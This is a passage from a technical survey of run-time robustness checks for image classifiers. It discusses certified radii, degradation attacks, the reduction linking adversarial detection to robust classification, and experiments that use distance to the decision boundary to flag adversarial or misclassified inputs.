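‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

If an attack moves an input x to a point x′ at most ε away, every point z within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x. If the robustness radius of x is greater than 2ε, every such z has the same class as x. The network is then locally robust at x′, and a complete verifier with enough time will prove it, so no attack within ε can cause the check to flag the input.

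If the radius r of x is between ε and 2ε, the attacker can make the check fail without changing the class. Let y be the nearest input with a different class, at distance r from x. The attacker moves x a distance ε along the straight line towards y, to a new input x′. Since ε is less than r, x′ has the same class as x. But y is now at distance r − ε, which is less than ε, so y is a counterexample at x′ and any sound check fails.

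| Radius of the original input | Result if nobody touches it | What a change of at most ε can do | Example at ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 2ε | pass | neither force a flag nor change the answer | (4, 2), radius 2.00 |
| between ε and 2ε | pass | force a flag but not change the answer | (3, 1), radius 0.60 |
| below ε | flag | change the answer, but only with a flag | (2, 1.5), radius 0.40 |

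The table assumes a complete verifier that has time to finish. An incomplete one may flag x′ even if the radius of x is far above 2ε. Certifying x at 2ε in advance prevents this with interval bounds, because shrinking the input region always produces ranges that lie inside the earlier ones. It may not prevent this with CROWN, because the rule for the lower line can give a looser bound when the region shrinks. If the input to a ReLU ranges from −1 to 0.9, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the range shrinks to −0.8 to 0.9, the slope becomes 1, and the lower bound falls to −0.8.

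In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Leino, Zhang and colleagues conclude that any defence based on checking local robustness is over-cautious, even with a complete verifier. The check fails if the network assigns another class to any point within ε of x′. But an attacker would have started from a valid input, and that point may not be one. In the example, the points across the boundary from (2.7, 0.6) may be patterns that no camera would produce. In experiments, they also caused state-of-the-art certified networks to flag inputs. These experiments matter mostly for what the system does after it abstains.

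These results limit how large ε can usefully be. Suppose a 4 and a 9 both pass at radius ε, each with its correct class. They must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and have to belong to both classes. For both to be safe from forced flags, their radii must exceed 2ε, so they must be more than 4ε apart. Mangal and colleagues assume that classes are at least 2ε apart and cite evidence that this holds in standard datasets. Immunity to forced flags requires twice that distance and a network whose boundary runs through the middle of the gap.

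### A stable answer can be wrong

The guarantee compares two answers from the same classifier without using the true class. If the network misclassifies x, x′ can pass with the same wrong class. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns one fixed class for every input. Every input passes at any radius, but the accuracy is poor.

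A second kind of error is possible even if the network classifies x correctly. The attacker may change x enough to turn it into something else, and the network still gives the old answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced such inputs from MNIST digits. For each original, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to compute a change within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. They also made some images by hand. A panel of people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least about 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

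When changes were limited to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic attempts and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded in changing the digit. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier certified to give the right label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the panel on 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid because the classifier's answer stayed constant, but the digit had changed in the images where it disagreed with the panel.

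A large robustness radius makes this error harder to catch. If the radius of x is above 2ε and some input within ε of x has a different true class, the attacker can change x to that input, and a complete verifier will certify the outdated answer. So ε has to be smaller than any change that alters the true class. No simple rule gives that size. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify an input by finding its nearest labelled example.

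The evidence comes from MNIST, where a perturbation limit of 0.4 is very large. At 0.3, the success rates fell to 21% and 26%. The researchers expect the same problem on photographs but could not show it, because nobody could yet train photograph classifiers to be robust to comparably large changes.

A failed check proves even less than a passed one. Mangal and colleagues state that failure "does not come with any guarantee". The share of failed checks that come from attacks depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs are answer-changing attacks within the budget, and that 5% of the untampered inputs fail. All 10 attacks fail the check, along with about 500 untampered inputs, so only about 2% of the failures come from attacks.

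### Attacks larger than the budget

In the linear example, an attacker who moves (2, 1.5) by 0.5 can get it across the boundary, but the resulting input fails the check. If the attacker moves it by 1.0 instead, it reaches (1.4, 0.7), where the score is −3 and the radius is 0.6. This adversarial example passes the check at ε = 0.5 with a valid certificate, even though its class is wrong.

Cullen and colleagues' first theorem states that a certificate of size ε may belong to a correct or an incorrect answer. The certificate alone therefore does not show whether anyone attacked the input. They object to the common description of a certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists. That description is accurate for an input that the network classifies correctly, provided the true class stays the same throughout the region. If the input is already adversarial, the nearest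 input that the network classifies differently may be one it classifies correctly.

The theorem of Cullen and colleagues is compatible with the guarantee of Mangal and colleagues because the two make different assumptions. The theorem puts no limit on the attacker, while the guarantee assumes that the attacker moves the input by at most ε. Mangal and colleagues use this limit in only one step of their proof, to infer that the original input lies within ε of the received input, x′. Without that step, a pass shows only that the answer is constant around x′. Cullen and colleagues grant that the class will not change if the attacker is known to stay within ε in the certified norm. They add that the input may still have been tampered with, but in that case the tampering did not change the answer.

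The check still forces an attacker to make a larger change to the input. Let r be the radius of the largest region around the original input x in which every input has the same class as x. Without a check, the attacker only has to move slightly more than r. With the check, every input within ε of the altered input x′ must have the wrong class, so that region cannot overlap the one around x. The attacker therefore has to move at least r + ε. For (2, 1.5), this raises the minimum from 0.4 to 0.9. A larger change is not necessarily harder to find, however, and published certificates can also help an attacker because they show where adversarial examples can and cannot lie.

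Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a practitioner can act on, whereas for Mangal and colleagues a pass carries a guarantee. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can justify a limit on the attacker. If a physical or procedural constraint keeps changes below ε, a pass rules out a successful attack. Without such a constraint, a pass is at best a favourable sign, and its value depends on how often attackers go beyond ε.

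### A radius in one norm covers little in another

A limit on the attacker has to be in the same norm as the check, or the guarantee shrinks. Cullen and colleagues derive the conversion. For an input with d values, a certified ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

r / √d.

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift each of an input's d values by δ. This moves the input an ℓ2 distance of δ√d, so the input leaves the certified ℓ2 ball of radius r once δ exceeds r/√d.

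A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.009. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, that is 2.3 steps per value, while attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly use 8. An ℓ2 check would need a radius of 1.74 to cover those attacks. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it is about 0.018 for an MNIST digit and about 0.0013 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

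Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 guarantee also loses most of the coverage. A certified ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single input value.

These are worst cases over all networks, and a particular network may be robust at much larger radii. The input (3, 1) has an ℓ2 radius of 0.60, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.60/√2, or 0.42. This barely underestimates the actual ℓ∞ radius of 0.43. For an input with 3,072 values, the difference could be far greater, but only a separate check in the other norm would establish it. Running both checks covers more attacks but takes more time.

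Some attacks make changes that aren't small in any norm. Wong and Kolter mention specially made glasses that fooled face-recognition software, and rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Turning a photograph by a few degrees leaves its content intact but can change thousands of pixel values by a large amount.

### Norm-bounded robustness as a minimum

Mangal and colleagues wrote their paper partly in answer to this kind of criticism. They acknowledge that the usual model of the attacker is too weak, because real attackers do not limit themselves to changes that are small in a norm, and also too strong, because many of them could not set every input value exactly as they wished.

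One argument for checking resistance to small changes is that it is a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters. A classifier that changes its answer because of an invisible shift in brightness is unfit for such a job, whatever else an attacker might try. Another is that methods developed for changes bounded by a norm often work for other changes too. For instance, a rotation depends on an angle, and a verifier can treat a range of angles much as it treats a range of pixel values.

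No better specification seems to be available. Ideally, a check would cover every input that a person would consider the same, but nobody has formally defined that set. A second network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might then fool both networks together, and the certificate would no longer be sound.

This is a good argument for requiring norm-bounded robustness but not for relying on it alone, because a network can meet a minimum requirement and still be insecure. Mangal and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and Cullen and colleagues mostly criticise the impression that words such as "guarantee" leave on users. They fear that a team that believes its classifier is certified may drop its other defences and end up worse off than before.

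### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A run-time check is one of many methods for detecting adversarial examples. Most of the others use statistical tests on the input or on the network's internal values, and their inventors have often reported high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging a suspicious input is closely related to classifying it correctly, although flagging seems easier.

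He defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust on x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and returns either the correct class or a rejection for every input within ε of x. Rejecting an untampered input counts as a failure, so a detector cannot score well by rejecting everything.

From any such detector Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier first runs the detector and returns its class if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that one. (If there is none, it guesses.)

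Suppose an attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and the detector is robust on x at ε. If the detector accepts x̂, its class is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search within ε/2 of x̂ is sure to find an accepted input, because x is in that range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so that input's class is also correct.

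A claim about robust detection at ε implies a claim about robust classification at ε/2. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Nobody could deploy the resulting classifier, because it relies on a search that may take far too long on a real network. But researchers can test whether a detection claim is plausible by comparing the classification claim it implies with results for robust classifiers, which have been studied much more.

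Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time. The table below shows some of the comparisons. Its last column gives the accuracy, under attacks half the size, of the best ordinary classifier he could find.

| Images and norm | ε claimed for the detector | Accuracy implied by the claim | Best classifier at ε/2 |
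| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet photographs, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Only the claim in the last row is plausible by this standard. The first is impossible to believe, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace one digit with another. Tramèr attributes most of the results to researchers testing their detectors on a fixed set of attacks rather than on attacks designed to evade the detector. Later attacks broke several of the 14.

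The reduction cannot prove a claim false, since an unlimited search might make a classifier more robust. Tramèr thinks this unlikely. His construction uses no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data rather than computing power limited robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for instance, networks could learn to resist every tested attack on their training images but did much worse on new ones.

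### What the reduction means for a run-time check

Tramèr also proved the converse, using a detector that is a run-time check. The detector uses a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2, which makes the detector robust at ε. The proof uses the halfway argument again. If x and an altered input no more than ε away both passed with different classes, the point midway between them would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible.

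A check at radius ε catches every answer-changing attack of size up to ε, whatever the original input. If the original input would itself have passed the check, the check catches such attacks up to size 2ε. An attack of size between ε and 2ε can therefore succeed only on inputs that the system would have flagged even without the attack.

Certified networks fit this relation closely. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a verified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255. By the converse, a complete check at 4/255 would turn this classifier into a detector with at least 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. A detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues designed and certified for the purpose reached 37% at 8/255, but it ran efficiently. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the purpose-built detector.

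The reduction limits how useful a sound check can be, but it does not weaken the check's guarantee, which holds for any network. If a system answers a certain share of untampered inputs correctly and also withstands attacks up to ε on them, then a classifier exists, however slow, that withstands attacks up to ε/2 on the same share. Adding a check roughly doubles the size of attack that a system can withstand at a given accuracy, and can't do much better. But the system also abstains on untampered inputs near the decision boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary data falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

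Tramèr's definition treats a rejected attack as a success for the defender, even where the attacker wanted a rejection. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead gives each rejection a penalty that depends on how far the attacker moved the input, and scores the classifier by the worse of the misclassification and the rejection that an attacker can cause. Under such a measure, an input with a radius between ε and 2ε is no longer fully protected.

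In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) extend the equivalence to attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They prove that for classification, detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent goals. The equivalence does not hold for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as generating text, where detection can achieve more.

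Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, observe that researchers had mostly used Tramèr's result to cast doubt on detectors, and they use it to build one. Their learning algorithm receives the incoming inputs, without labels, before it selects a classifier. In theory, adding a rejection rule at ε/3 lets this approach tolerate attacks three times as large, although it may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical version reached 73.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. These accuracies come from tests with strong attacks and are not certified, so a better attack could lower them.

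### How many inputs pass

The guarantee fixes the meaning of a pass, while the number of passes depends on the network, the verifier and the inputs.

Wong and Kolter's two MNIST networks show how much the share of certified answers can vary. The first had ordinary training and misclassified 1.07% of test images, but at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, their verifier could not certify the correct answer for any of them. They trained the second to be easy to certify. It misclassified 1.80%, and the verifier certified the correct answer for 94.18% at the same budget. Although the theorem applies equally to both networks, a run-time check on the first would have withheld every correct answer.

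Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's verified robust accuracy, taken over all the inputs it might receive, is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack within ε, provided that the true class never changes within that distance. Engineers can only measure verified robust accuracy on a finite test set, so Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to limit how far the measured value is likely to be from the true one. With 1,000 test images from the same source as the live inputs, the two are within about 4.3 percentage points of each other with 95% confidence, and with 10,000 they are within about 1.4.

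## Experiments that use distance to the boundary as a warning sign

The guarantee does not cover attacks larger than ε or mistakes the classifier makes without an attacker. A check might still stop many of these if misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. No theorem establishes whether they do, so researchers have to measure it. Liu and colleagues ran the first such experiment with a verifier in 2020. They computed the certified radii of several hundred inputs and measured how well a small radius predicted a wrong answer.

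### Six groups of inputs

The team used the ERAN verifier from ETH Zurich, which has a complete mode and a much faster incomplete one, and measured all distances in the ℓ∞ norm. For each of the main networks, they took 100 inputs from each of six groups. Two groups were unaltered test images, one that the network classified correctly and one that it misclassified. The other four were successful adversarial examples. Two of these came from FGSM, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, with steps of 0.1 and 0.05 per pixel. The third came from C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth came from HopSkipJump, which also looks for a small change but uses only the network's answers, not its weights.

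The first experiment used an MNIST network small enough for a complete verifier to compute exact radii. The network had three hidden layers of 30 neurons and an accuracy of 95.82%. Even at this size, each call to the verifier took 11 seconds on average. The correctly classified images had much larger radii than the other five groups. The incomplete verifier gave the same pattern on this network and on a convolutional MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy. The table shows average certified radii for the first ten inputs in each group.

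| Network | Correct | Natural errors | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | C&W | HopSkipJump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 30 | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 0.0091 | 0.0066 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 0.0055 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The team trained 34 networks, 31 of them for MNIST. On every MNIST network, the correctly classified inputs had the largest average radius.

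### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to use this pattern is to reject every input whose certified radius is below a threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from the highest false-alarm rate that the application can tolerate. For the convolutional MNIST network, they report the percentage of each group that different thresholds would reject:

| Threshold | Correct (false alarms) | Natural errors | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | C&W | HopSkipJump |
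| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 27 | 48 | 91 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 28 | 42 | 57 | 77 | 100 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.008 | 2 | 66 | 88 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.012 | 8 | 89 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 13 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.016 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a threshold of 0.010, the check rejects nearly all the attacks with a 3% false alarm rate. Natural errors are the hardest group to catch. Rejecting the last quarter of them requires a threshold of 0.016, which also rejects 24% of the correct answers.

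Natural errors are also rare. The network is 98.62% accurate, so it misclassifies 138 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. At a threshold of 0.010, the check would flag about 104 of those errors and about 296 correct answers, so roughly three quarters of the flags on untampered images would be false alarms. The error rate among released answers would fall from 1.38% to about 0.36%.

All these rates come from small samples. Three false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%. The team repeated the test with 100 random inputs per group and got similar figures, including 4% false alarms and 80% of natural errors at 0.010. The repeat is only weak confirmation for the natural errors, because both sets of 100 came from the same 138 images and must share at least 62.

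The threshold of 0.010 is also specific to this one network. The average radius of correctly classified inputs ranged from 0.0028 to 0.0249 across the MNIST networks, and on the network with the lowest average, a threshold of 0.010 would reject most correct answers. Even retraining the same design may make a threshold unsuitable, since the certified shares that Le and Cao measured varied so much with the random seed. An engineer would have to choose the threshold again for every new version of a network.

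### Why rough radii were good enough

A threshold only has to separate large radii from small ones, so it can work on inaccurate radii if they keep the inputs in roughly the right order. On the small network, every certified radius above zero was at least 44% of the exact one. If one input's exact radius is more than about 2.3 times another's, its certified radius must therefore be larger too. The average radius for correct answers was between 2.5 and 25 times the average for each other group, so the lost precision probably rarely mattered.

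The threshold is still valid even though the exact radii on the convolutional network are unknown, because the engineer chooses it by looking at radii from the same verifier. If the verifier understated every radius by half, the engineer would pick a threshold half as large. The engineer could not make this adjustment in a check at a fixed ε.

### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

The strongest attacks in the experiment were the easiest to flag because they left the altered inputs closest to the boundary. For the linear classifier from the first section, the input (2, 1.5) lies 0.4 from the boundary. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change might move it 0.41, leaving a radius of only 0.01. The cruder attacks in the earlier examples moved it 0.5 and 1.0, leaving radii of 0.10 and 0.6. C&W and HopSkipJump minimize the change, so their results lie right beside the boundary.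 FGSM takes one step of fixed size and often overshoots. A smaller step overshoots less, which is why the 0.05 step is easier to catch than the 0.1 step in the threshold table.

Overshoot can't be the full explanation in a deep network. FGSM shifted pixels by up to 0.1, yet the resulting images had an average certified radius of only 0.0055 on the convolutional MNIST network. Liu and colleagues believe that adversarial examples often lie in regions where the network's output changes steeply. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points to training, which repeatedly lowers the network's error on real images and so tends to leave them well inside their class. Ordinary training doesn't do this for the wrong answers an attack produces. Both explanations fit the measurements, but neither team isolated the cause.

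### The failure on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the method failed to detect FGSM examples. The network was based on LeNet-5, an old, small design, and had an accuracy of 73.66%. C&W and HopSkipJump examples still had far smaller radii than correct answers, and natural errors had about half the average radius of correct answers. But the two sets of FGSM examples had average radii of 0.0017 and 0.0016, compared with 0.0017 for correct answers, so no threshold could separate them from correct answers. In two versions of the network with other activation functions, the FGSM examples with the larger step had slightly larger radii than the correct answers.

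Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy for this result. A network that misclassifies a quarter of ordinary photographs has many regions of wrong answers scattered among the regions of correct ones. Correctly classified inputs therefore also lie close to a boundary, and a single large step can move an input well inside a wrong region. More accurate CIFAR-10 networks existed, but they used layer types that verifiers could not yet handle.

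Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in a different method, which measures how hard an input is to attack. They scored the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Against FGSM, their best version reached 0.71 on a CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy and 0.90 on a better network. This difference supports the explanation, although the attack settings also differed between the two tests.

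Coarse measurement may also have hidden real differences between the groups. In the first MNIST experiment, the binary search for each radius stopped at an accuracy of 0.001. If the CIFAR-10 search used the same setting, the average radius of 0.0017 was less than twice that accuracy.

### Testing the distribution of radii

Liu and colleagues worried that attackers who know of the check could produce adversarial examples with large radii. They hoped to make this harder with a second test, which requires the radii of accepted inputs to follow the same distribution as the radii of correctly classified inputs.

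The idea depends on that distribution having a recognisable shape. For each network, the team tested whether the certified radii of 100 correctly classified inputs followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. The test gives a p-value, which is low if a normal distribution would seldom produce such data. They count 25 of the 34 networks as normal because the p-value was above 0.05, which leaves nine, but the values they list are below 0.05 for twelve. A p-value above 0.05 is also weak evidence of a normal distribution, since 100 radii may be too few to reveal a moderate departure from one. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) tried a log-normal curve, which has a longer tail on one side, but it did not fit most of the networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training). A defender therefore can't assume a shape without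 measuring it for each network.

The run-time version keeps a sliding window of the last 50 accepted radii. It accepts a new input if the input's radius is at least 0.014, or if adding that radius to the window lowers the p-value by no more than 0.001. The trial used 100 correctly classified inputs, one natural error and 400 adversarial examples. When the inputs arrived group by group, the method rejected the natural error, all 400 adversarial examples and only three of the correctly classified inputs. The radius condition alone would have rejected 13 correctly classified inputs.

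Inputs in live traffic are not sorted. When the team shuffled the inputs, the method rejected five correct answers on average over ten runs. They also report a figure of 28 for adversarial examples, which could mean that the method rejected only 28 or that it let 28 through. Even if it let only 28 through, the plain threshold would have stopped all of those, and the window gave just eight fewer false alarms in exchange. The team had no method for choosing the two cut-offs. The window also needs the radius itself, which takes several verifier calls per input, while a threshold takes one.

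### Estimates of closeness without a proof

A small radius doesn't have to be proved if it is only a warning sign. Several methods estimate how close an input is to the boundary without proving it, and they work on networks that a verifier can't handle.

The CLEVER score estimates the radius from how steep the network is near the input. If the margin between the top two classes is 2 and can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, the boundary must be at least 0.2 away. CLEVER measures the steepness at random points around the input and uses the largest values to estimate the steepest slope in the region. The score is not a certificate, because the network may be steeper somewhere between the sampled points.

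Liu and colleagues ran CLEVER on their two main MNIST networks and found that it separated correct answers from the other groups less clearly than certified radii did. On the small network, its estimates were also much further from the exact radii. Zhao and colleagues found a wide separation on MNIST, where scores averaged 3.56 for ordinary images, 0.11 for FGSM examples and 0.0004 for C&W examples. On CIFAR-10, the averages for ordinary images and FGSM examples were much closer, at 0.39 and 0.27. Computing the scores took about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. ERAN's incomplete mode took less than a second per call on the smallest network Liu and colleagues used, so a proof can be faster than this estimate on a network that size.

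Mutation testing changes the network instead of the input. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made hundreds of slightly altered copies of a classifier, for example by reversing the signs of a few randomly chosen neurons' weights. They kept only copies with at least 90% of the original accuracy. Each mutation shifts the decision boundary a little, so an input near the boundary should change class in many copies. The label change rate is the share of copies that classify the input differently from the original network.

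On MNIST, with 5% of the neurons altered, the average flip rate was 3.9% for correctly classified images, 32.5% for natural errors and between 27.7% and 59.1% for five kinds of attack. C&W examples had the lowest rate of the five attacks, which fits badly with the explanation, because an attack that minimises the change should end up nearest the boundary and flip most often. The flip rate when the boundary is moved at random is evidently not an exact measure of the distance to it.

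At run time, the detector passes the input through one mutated copy of the network after another and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide. With the best kind of mutation, it detected 96.4% of the bad inputs on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. It raised false alarms on 10.3% of correctly classified images on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. If the copies are made in advance, a decision takes less than a tenth of a second.

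The method of Zhao and colleagues attacks each incoming input and counts the steps until the class changes. Few steps suggest that the input was already near the boundary. FGSM is useless for this purpose, because it always takes one step, so they used iterative attacks such as BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. They compared the method with mutation testing on the same networks, setting the threshold so that the false-alarm rate was no higher:

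| Method | MNIST attacks detected | Network runs on MNIST (attacked / ordinary) | CIFAR-10 attacks detected | Network runs on CIFAR-10 (attacked / ordinary) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation testing | 96.4% | 66 / 463 | 90.6% | 67 / 376 |
| Attack effort (BIM) | 99.8% | 16 / 148 | 93.0% | 14 / 65 |

Measuring attack effort detected more attacks and took less computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the BIM version detected 95.2% of attacks with about 10% false alarms and needed only one to four runs per image.

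*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta and Henzinger, 2025) describes a monitor that stores past inputs and raises an alarm when two similar ones have received dissimilar outputs. The monitor does no probing and needs no access to the network's weights, but it can detect an unstable answer only if the system has already processed a close neighbour of the input.

Different estimates of the distance to the boundary can disagree. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a study of software that optimises networks for particular hardware, found that radii estimated by random sampling had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86 with attack budgets. Two methods with a correlation of 0.5 would flag noticeably different inputs.

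### Does distance add anything to confidence?

A network's own confidence already provides a warning sign without extra computation. The usual measure is the softmax probability, which converts the network's scores into percentages that add up to 100. Liu and colleagues did not compare the radius with it, so their experiment does not show whether a verifier catches natural errors that low confidence would have missed. For a linear classifier with two classes, it would catch none, because the radius is the size of the score divided by a constant, so radius and confidence rank the inputs in the same order.

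*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still computes certified radii by binary search for 1,000 MNIST images, but it does so to test a faster verifier rather than to find errors. The newer experiments that compare distance with confidence use estimated distances.

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated the radius by binary search with FGSM as the attack. This method can overestimate the radius, whereas certification can underestimate it. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and about 97.5% accuracy, the estimated radius distinguished natural errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence. They then trained networks to keep misclassified examples near the boundary and correct ones far from it, which raised the AUROC to 0.959 for the radius and 0.937 for confidence.

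On ImageNet, the order reversed, and with the same special training confidence scored 0.868 and the radius 0.847. Estimating the radius precisely was again unimportant. On CIFAR-10, a crude formula that needs only two forward runs of the network and one gradient calculation scored 0.957, while a search with the much stronger PGD attack scored 0.965 and was about 90 times slower.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a looser notion of stability. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a slight rotation, blur and noise, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On untampered images, this consistency score detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks they tried. For one family, its AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876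 for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

They also proved a result that helps to explain the failure. If a change to the image flips the class, the network's scores must have moved far enough to close the gap between the top two, so

margin ≤ √2 · ‖change in the scores‖.

A single run on the original image already gives the margin. Perturbing the image adds information only if, at the same margin, the scores move further when the classification is wrong than when it is right. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, which is close to guessing.

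The same reasoning applies to the robustness radius, which depends on both the margin and the steepness of the network in its most vulnerable direction. The radius can predict errors better than the margin only if that steepness differs between right and wrong answers. Yan and Weng's CIFAR-10 results suggest that it sometimes does, but their ImageNet results suggest that the difference is not reliable.

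The comparison comes out differently under attack, because an attack can make the network very confident in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured how well each score separated attacked images from untouched ones. With changes of up to 2/255, the consistency score reached 0.83 and softmax confidence 0.37, which is worse than guessing. At 8/255, they reached 0.73 and 0.02. A measure of stability is therefore worth the extra computation mainly where someone may tamper with the inputs. The consistency score also weakened as the attack grew, as the radius did with the larger FGSM step.

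### Attackers who know about the check

Liu and colleagues tested only attacks designed without knowledge of the check. They say an informed attacker would struggle to produce adversarial examples with large radii that also fit the normal distribution, but they did not test this. Many earlier detectors looked just as good against fixed attacks but failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

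An attacker who knows about a threshold can try to evade it by moving the input further past the boundary. The FGSM results in the threshold table suggest that this would make detection less likely. Doubling the step from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the detection rate at a threshold of 0.008 from 100% to 88%, although FGSM does not aim for a large radius.

A threshold on the radius from a sound verifier still gives some protection that no attacker can remove. If an input has a certified radius of 0.010, changing each pixel by up to 0.010, or about two and a half steps on the usual brightness scale of 255, cannot change its classification. But the FGSM attacks used steps of 0.05 and 0.1, five and ten times as large. The check flagged the attacked inputs because their radii happened to be small, which no theorem guarantees. An engineer also chooses ε based on what an attacker can do, but tunes a threshold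 based on how many false alarms users will accept. CLEVER, mutation testing and attack effort give no guarantee at any distance, so their protection is entirely empirical.

Two of the teams tested their own methods against adaptive attacks. Zhao and colleagues combined attack effort with a second detector for large changes and, on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training as well. They report that the success rate of their adaptive attacks fell from 100% to 0% on MNIST and from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10. These results are for the whole combination, and a better attack could succeed more often.

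Kalita and Singh designed the attack both to change the class and to keep the new class stable under the six mild changes. The table shows the results at 4/255 for different weights on stability.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

Attacks that strongly emphasized stability completely defeated the detector, but hardly any of them changed the answer. The middle row is more worrying for a defender because most attacks succeeded and detection was mediocre. Kalita and Singh tried only this one kind of adaptive attack and do not claim that the detector is robust.

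### Counterexamples that really do resemble the other class

A check can also fail because a nearby image reasonably belongs to another class. A sloppily written 0 may lie within ε of an image that most people would read as a 6. If the network classifies the first as 0 and the second as 6, it violates local robustness even though both answers are reasonable.

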